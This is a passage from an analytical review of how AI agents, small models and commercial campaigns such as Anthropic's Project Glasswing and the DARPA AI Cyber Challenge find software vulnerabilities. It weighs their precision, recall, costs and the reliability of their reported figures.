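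Even for familiar flaws, the agents often failed to recognise the relevant operations. In one case, a kernel function allocated memory with `nlmsg_new` and returned without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, but did not recognise that `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. The flaws they missed tended to be in longer files.

The researchers then gave the tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, and tested them again on 50 memory leaks:

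| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 48% |

A short list of function names therefore helped the agents a great deal, and it helped CodeQL and RepoAudit, which follow fixed procedures, even more. But these lists were perfect, and a team working on an unfamiliar project would have to make its own. The researchers report only recall for this test, so the lists' effect on false alarms is unknown.

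They also classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms, using Codex again with human checks. In 63% of them, the tool had flagged a harmless operation as dangerous. For example, IRIS treated Java's `Map.put()`, which stores a value in a table, as a place where an attacker's input could do damage. In 15%, the tool hadn't followed the code far enough across functions or files, and in 9% it had missed something that made the code safe, such as a check.

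The 63% figure is a poor guide to why agents raise false alarms. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced nearly half of these cases. The researchers also gave each false alarm a single cause and checked for mistaken operations first, so an alarm with several causes usually ended up in that category. For Claude Code alone, they attributed 42% of false alarms to mistaken operations, 19% to code it hadn't followed far enough, and 18% to overlooked safeguards.

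Some false alarms came from a project's own coding conventions. Of CodeQL's 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in gpac, a multimedia program, 4,827 concerned functions that never return a null pointer when used as the project intends. Antaeus's last step is designed to handle this kind of repetition by dropping warnings that recur across similar code.

Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project, or about $3.70 per warning judged real. Claude Code averaged $9.67 per project, or about $8.30 per warning judged real. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost an average of $173 per C or C++ project, and $1,248 for the most expensive one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the cost of a confirmed vulnerability, because the judges read the code and did not have to show that an attacker could use the flaw.

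### Naming files for a described weakness

Antares is a family of small language models trained to search a repository for one type of weakness, given its description. The largest has 3 billion parameters. Vijay and colleagues tested them on 500 tasks from 290 repositories. In each task, a model can run 15 commands to search and read files. It then either submits a ranked list of files or answers that the weakness is absent.

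| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 31.0% | 22.1% |
| Antares-3B | 30.3% | 22.1% |
| Antares-1B | 26.2% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Semgrep | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| CodeQL | 2.5% | 3.0% |

These are averages over tasks. Antares-3B did almost as well as GPT-5.5, and better than GLM-5.2, an open model about 250 times its size. Antares-3B submitted an average of 1.8 files per task. A list that short with a precision of 30% is very useful to someone who would otherwise have to choose among hundreds or thousands of files, although they still have to find the vulnerable function within the file.

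Scores fell steeply as repositories grew, which the averages don't show. Antares-3B had an F1 of 83% on repositories under 100 KB, but below 4% on the most complex quarter of the tasks. Large projects contain a lot of harmless code that looks suspicious, and the models often found plausible files but couldn't tell which one had the flaw. Flaws spread over five or more files were also very hard to locate, since a model might find one of the files and miss the rest.

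Models scored about the same on critical flaws as on minor ones, so the flaws they find most easily are not necessarily the most dangerous.

When Vijay and colleagues let GPT-5.5 use 30 commands instead of 15, its score rose slightly. With 100 commands, the score fell sharply because the model collected more candidates than it could sort out. This fits Heelan's experience with larger inputs, and suggests that an agent needs both more commands and a good way to rank what it finds.

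Small models make it cheap to search many repositories or repeat a search. Running all 500 tasks cost less than $1 with Antares-3B on a rented processor and $141 with GPT-5.5.

The models submit ordered lists of files, but the scores don't depend on the order, so the trial doesn't show how well the models rank the files they list.

Models can answer that the flaw is absent, which matters in real searches because most repositories don't contain most types of flaw. But every task in this trial did contain the flaw, so that answer was always wrong. Antares-3B submitted no files in 4.0% of tasks and Antares-1B in 0.6%. The benchmark has a second phase with repaired code, where the right answer is that the flaw is absent, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it.

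The models might do badly in that phase. Their reinforcement learning used repositories with known vulnerabilities, and the reward discouraged them from concluding too early that a repository had none. A model trained this way may well name a file in almost any repository. If it did, and only one repository in ten had the weakness, its precision would fall from 30% to about 3%.

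## Evidence from AI bug-finding campaigns on real software

Teams that search real software for unknown vulnerabilities also start from imprecise rankings, but their rankings don't need to be right very often. They rank the code using little compute, have many agents study the highest-ranked code in parallel, and discard the reports that fail verification.

Here is an invented example with a shortlist of 1,000 functions, five of them vulnerable:

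| Stage | Items left | Really vulnerable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Agents' reports | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Reports with an input that crashes the program | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The final reports are all correct, even though 99.5% of the shortlisted functions had no vulnerability. The filtering that achieves this precision also lowers recall. The agents overlooked one vulnerability, and verification discarded another because no test input triggered it. The campaign also could not find any vulnerabilities outside the shortlist. The precision of a campaign's final reports is therefore very weak evidence of the precision of its ranking, but companies usually publish only the first figure.

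### Rating files with Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a campaign of this kind at Anthropic. The company had released the model only to selected organisations, and its own researchers used it to search open-source software as follows:

1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
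2. Starting with the highest-rated files, the researchers give each agent one file to focus on. The agent reads the code, guesses at possible flaws and runs the program to test its guesses. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a demonstration.
3. A last agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This step removes bugs that are real but affect almost nobody.

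The ratings depend mostly on what kind of work a file does, much like the imports that predicted vulnerabilities in Mozilla. A five-level scale produces many ties, but they matter little if the team can study every file in the top group.

Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand such searches on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The searches cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The code checks the end of a range of numbers sent by the other machine but not the start. This is usually harmless, but a start value about two billion away from the expected range makes a later comparison overflow, and the system then writes to an invalid address. Code that reads network packets fits the description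 of a 5, but so does plenty of sound code, so this flaw could only be found through the closer study.

The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A team that wanted only that flaw would have had to budget close to the whole $20,000. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, each cost up to $500 on average, and about 4% of the runs produced one.

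That 4% is the closest available figure to the file ranking's precision, but it is rough because an agent may have missed a flaw in its file and several runs may have studied the same file. The ranking's lift over random selection can't be calculated, because nobody knows what share of OpenBSD's files are vulnerable.

Measuring the ranking would require the number of findings at each of the five ratings, which Carlini and colleagues don't report. Suppose a project has 1,000 files, 100 of them rated 5, and the agents make 40 findings. If 30 of the findings are in files rated 5, the top rating has a lift of 7.5. If only four are, the rating is no better than random choice. Agents would also have to study some low-rated files, since a team that stops halfway down the list will find nothing at the bottom. Sending a few agents to randomly chosen files would settle the question with fairly little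 compute.

Another Anthropic test suggests that much of the campaign's success comes from how the agents study the code. The company ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were given the same entry points, so the difference can't come from choosing better ones.

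### Checking for crashes

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. AddressSanitizer monitors a program's memory use and stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Agents sometimes report flaws that don't exist, but a crash recorded by AddressSanitizer is good evidence that a flaw is real. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

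The same check worked on the video software FFmpeg. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000, and the researchers said they had not yet seen a false positive. One finding was a 16-year-old flaw in a video decoder, triggered only when a single frame has 65,536 slices. Frames in ordinary videos have a handful, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed the flaw.

With a check this reliable, no person has to read the false guesses, so each one uses up only some computing time. Low precision in the ranking then matters mainly because it raises the cost of finding each bug, as discussed in the section on base rates. But a crash only proves that the program has an error, and people still have to judge whether that error matters for security. The researchers think the FFmpeg flaw, for example, would be hard to turn into a working attack.

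### What the 90.8% in Project Glasswing measures

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, the company's scans of open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, external firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled these figures, warned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample.

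Echo's suspicion seems right. Anthropic's own update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. Candidates with these ratings made up about 92% of those reviewed but only 27% of all candidates. This fits the April account by Carlini and colleagues, who said they send the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers.

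The remaining candidates could be more or less likely to be real. Subtracting one set of figures from the other leaves 148 reviewed candidates with lower ratings, 139 of them confirmed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two sets don't match exactly (Anthropic reviewed a few of the severe candidates itself) and 148 is less than 1% of the nearly 17,000 lower-rated candidates. The precision of the full list would be 7.5% if every unreviewed candidate were false, and over 99% if every one were real.

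Neither number would measure the precision of the file ranking, because agents had already studied the code, tested their guesses and filtered the reports before anyone counted a candidate. In the OpenBSD campaign, only about 4% of runs produced a finding, but 90% of those findings could still have been real.

### Later results from maintainers

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives newer figures from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the number of candidates had reached 37,966. Anthropic listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 it had withdrawn.

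Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were true positives, and Garrity questioned how it had counted duplicates and withdrawals. Counting only withdrawals as failures gives 94.3%, which is close to the claim but may be a coincidence. Counting duplicates as failures too gives 72%. A duplicate can describe a real vulnerability, but somebody still has to read it and match it to the earlier report.

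Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, so precision was at most 44%. He had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes an earlier batch of five reports, which contained one vulnerability, three false positives and one ordinary bug.

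Curl is only one project, so these results don't refute the overall figure. Reports on a project with few vulnerabilities left should also have lower precision, just as a detector has lower precision when vulnerabilities are rare. Anthropic had also begun sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. If curl's reports were among these, Stenberg was doing the verification that outside firms had done for the 1,900.

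Reviewers can also disagree about which findings count as real. A finding can describe a bug correctly even if attackers can't reach the code, someone has already reported the flaw, and it lies outside what the project promises to protect. Garrity notes that a maintainer may ask about each of these.

The best evidence that AI bug-finding campaigns find useful bugs probably comes from developers who fixed them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. These counts measure the campaigns' yield but not their precision.

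### Ranking the reports by severity

When a campaign produces more reports than people can check, it needs a second ranking to decide which to check first. Glasswing used the model's severity ratings, whose accuracy depends a lot on who judges them. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had confirmed that 62% of the candidates the model rated high or critical were real and that severe. In Garrity's later analysis of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

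Mythos Preview's ratings can be wrong. It rated as critical a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, but the maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to identify from source code, as Help Net Security notes.

Sorting reports by severity can still give a precise shortlist. Leano (2026), in *Xint’s False Positive Rate*, describes scans by Xint, a commercial tool from the security company Theori. A scan of 600,000 lines of OpenSSL flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities, 17 of them critical. A researcher produced a working demonstration for 14 of the 17, so precision at 17 was 82%. Results were similar for the most severe findings in the document program Ghostscript (17 of 21) and the database Postgres (21 of 27).

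Checking each item usually took 15 to 20 minutes, so the 17 would have taken about five hours and all 411 about three working weeks. Leano, who works for the vendor, acknowledges that the less severe findings may have a different false positive rate. Nobody reported testing the other 394 in OpenSSL, so the whole scan's precision is unknown.

### How finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge chose code to study

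More detail is available on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that finalists had to publish their systems. In the August 2025 final, seven fully automatic systems searched C and Java projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the systems' code and their results on 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted.

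The teams chose their targets in quite different ways. Some details in the table come from *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by Trail of Bits, which finished second.

| Place | Team | How the system decided what to study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Found and filtered candidates with language models and other tools, and steered some fuzzers towards places that static analysers had flagged |
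| 2 | Trail of Bits | Had no separate candidate step; agents judged the code while trying to write an input that triggers a flaw |
| 3 | Theori | Scored every candidate with a language model and sent the top fifth to agents |
| 4 | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | Ran thousands of agents in parallel, using 23 different strategies |
| 5 and 7 | Shellphish and Lacrosse | Ranked candidates by weighted votes from several tools and models |
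| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | Relied mainly on fuzzing, with language models in a supporting role |

According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the most expensive task in its system was looking for vulnerabilities in a target function. Because single agents were unreliable, the fourth-placed team ran many of them, using a mix of models. Its agents produced about 90% of its crashing inputs by reasoning directly about the code.

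Theori's system, RoboDuck, is the clearest example of a cheap ranking followed by expensive study. Theori (2025), in *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck*, describes these steps:

1. A static analyser, Infer, and two language models search the code for possible bugs. The language models read some functions one at a time and also read large chunks containing several related files. Agents would cost too much at this stage, so each piece gets a single model call.
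2. A model judges whether each resulting report is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck uses the probabilities of these words, from several samples, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. This costs about $0.001 per report.
3. An agent that can browse the source code studies the top 20% of reports, or fewer if the budget runs out. This costs about $0.50 per report.
4. Agents running on three different models try in parallel to write an input that triggers each surviving bug. When one succeeds, RoboDuck stops the other two.

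RoboDuck scores reports by comparing the probabilities of two words, a method that did poorly on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Its task is easier because the model judges a report that already claims a specific bug, and RoboDuck uses the score only to set priorities.

About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false, so if RoboDuck had 20,000 reports with the same precision, 20 would be real. Having agents study all of them would cost $10,000, or $500 per real bug. Scoring them all would cost $20, and studying only the top fifth would cost another $2,000. If the top fifth contained all 20 real bugs, each would cost about $100 to find. If the scores were no better than chance, it would contain only about four, and each would again cost about $500, so the ranking would save nothing per bug and exclude the other 16. Theori gives the prices but not the share of real bugs that reached the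 top fifth, so the actual saving could be anywhere in that range.

### Measured effects in the contest

The contest scores don't measure how precisely the systems ranked functions, because a low score could result from a poor ranking, an outage or a bad choice of strategy. Zhang and colleagues found that system failures explained much of the difference between teams. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably helped stop two systems that had been doing well.

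The contest offers indirect evidence that narrowing the search helps. In some challenges, the systems received a recent code change and had to find the flaw it introduced. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, much shorter than a whole project. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on every challenge, without ranking by a language model, and it found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. The finalists together found 22 that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges that came with a code change.

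The same challenges offer little evidence that steering fuzzers towards suspicious code helps. Two teams did this, but every vulnerability they found in the code changes was also found by at least one team that did not. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models' reasoning for most of the success there.

False alarms cost teams very little unless there were a lot of them. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the fourth-placed team's paper, gives the rule. If r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score by:

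accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Theori still lost enough to fall from second place to third, because only 62% of its crashing inputs and 32% of its patches were valid. Most of the invalid submissions came in bursts on a few challenges.

Some systems also discarded real vulnerabilities during verification. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux services, caused a crash only on the second run with the same input, so systems that ran each input once discarded a correct answer. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a checking tool other than AddressSanitizer, and only one team handled it properly. In another project, five separate overflows in one function looked so similar that some systems merged them as duplicates. Teams can fix these engineering mistakes, but each one lowered recall after the search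 had succeeded.

### Three models on the same code

In November 2026, Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same three open-source projects, using the same search framework and validation process (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach. Repeats are not false alarms, so dividing 121 by 446 doesn't give the models' precision.

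Only one of the 121 issues was found by all three models. Another 20 were found by two models, and the remaining 100 by just one.

Such a low overlap suggests that all three missed a lot. Suppose the projects contain N issues and each model has the same chance q of finding any one of them, independently of the others. The models made 143 individual discoveries (100 + 2 × 20 + 3) and agreed 23 times when compared two at a time (20 + 3). That gives two equations:

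3Nq = 143

3Nq² = 23

Dividing the second by the first gives q ≈ 16%, and N is then about 300. With these values, the expected counts are 101 issues found by only one model, 19 found by exactly two, and one found by all three, which almost exactly match the observed counts. On this estimate, each model found about a sixth of the issues, and the three together found about 40%.

The estimate is rough because its assumptions are surely not quite true. The true total will be higher than estimated if some issues are easier for every model to find, because the models will then agree more often than they would by chance. It will be lower if some of the 121 issues are false alarms, which different models are unlikely to share. Echo sent the 55 issues the models had rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity.

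Low overlap also makes agreement between models a poor filter. Keeping only the issues that at least two models reported would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues. Agreement between repeated runs of one model was a better guide in the Snyk test, but Mitchell doesn't say whether Echo confirmed a higher share of the issues that two models reported than of the rest.

A team with a limited budget may gain more from adding a second model than from choosing a more expensive one. The search cost $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Claude Mythos. Claude Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GLM-5.3 found validated issues that the other two missed. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since a single model's reports also vary between runs, as the ten scans of Pillow showed. Repeating the search with each model would help show how much is due to chance and how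 much to differences between the models.

Echo has a commercial interest in the conclusion that finding vulnerabilities with one model isn't enough. Outsiders also can't check the results yet, because Echo is withholding the names of the three projects while it reports the flaws to their developers.

### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. The missing permission check that Antaeus found in libvirt is a logic bug, meaning the program breaks a rule it should follow but otherwise runs normally. AddressSanitizer can't detect such a flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs.

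*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and let it submit up to 1,000 test inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input made the unrepaired and repaired versions behave differently. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the code broke. They ran each method three times per bug.

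| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a given result | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

Even the 13 for symbolic execution come mostly from the model's reading of the code, since the engine itself confirmed only two. Fuzzing did so badly because a fuzzer needs a visible sign of failure, and logic bugs usually produce none.

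Knowing the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. A summary of what each repository needed to protect helped Antaeus in a similar way. An agent looking for logic bugs therefore needs a good shortlist of functions and also has to work out what each one is supposed to guarantee.

Newer models do better at this. When reviewing code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. In *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian news report on the study, Antipov (2026) cautions that the set is small and that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs.

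These results measure recall only. A model could submit 999 useless inputs and still get credit for the last one, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms a reviewer would face. The test also relied on the repaired version of the code, which doesn't exist for an unknown bug, so in a real search somebody has to decide whether the program's behaviour is wrong.

That decision is easier when a program's rules are explicit. Linux's eBPF verifier is supposed to reject unsafe programs before they run inside the kernel, and the Rust compiler is supposed to reject code that uses memory after releasing it. If either accepts a program that breaks its rule, that program demonstrates the bug. Anthropic's researchers found more than a hundred violations in the eBPF verifier and several dozen in the Rust compiler. One of the eBPF flaws dated from 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges.

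The methods found 316 other bugs in old versions of the projects they tested. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, which is good independent evidence that those were real. Anthropic is reporting the other 127. When neither a crash nor an existing fix can show whether a bug is real, people have to check it. In an earlier project, Anthropic found hundreds of potential bugs in Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and its researchers reviewed each one by hand before reporting it.
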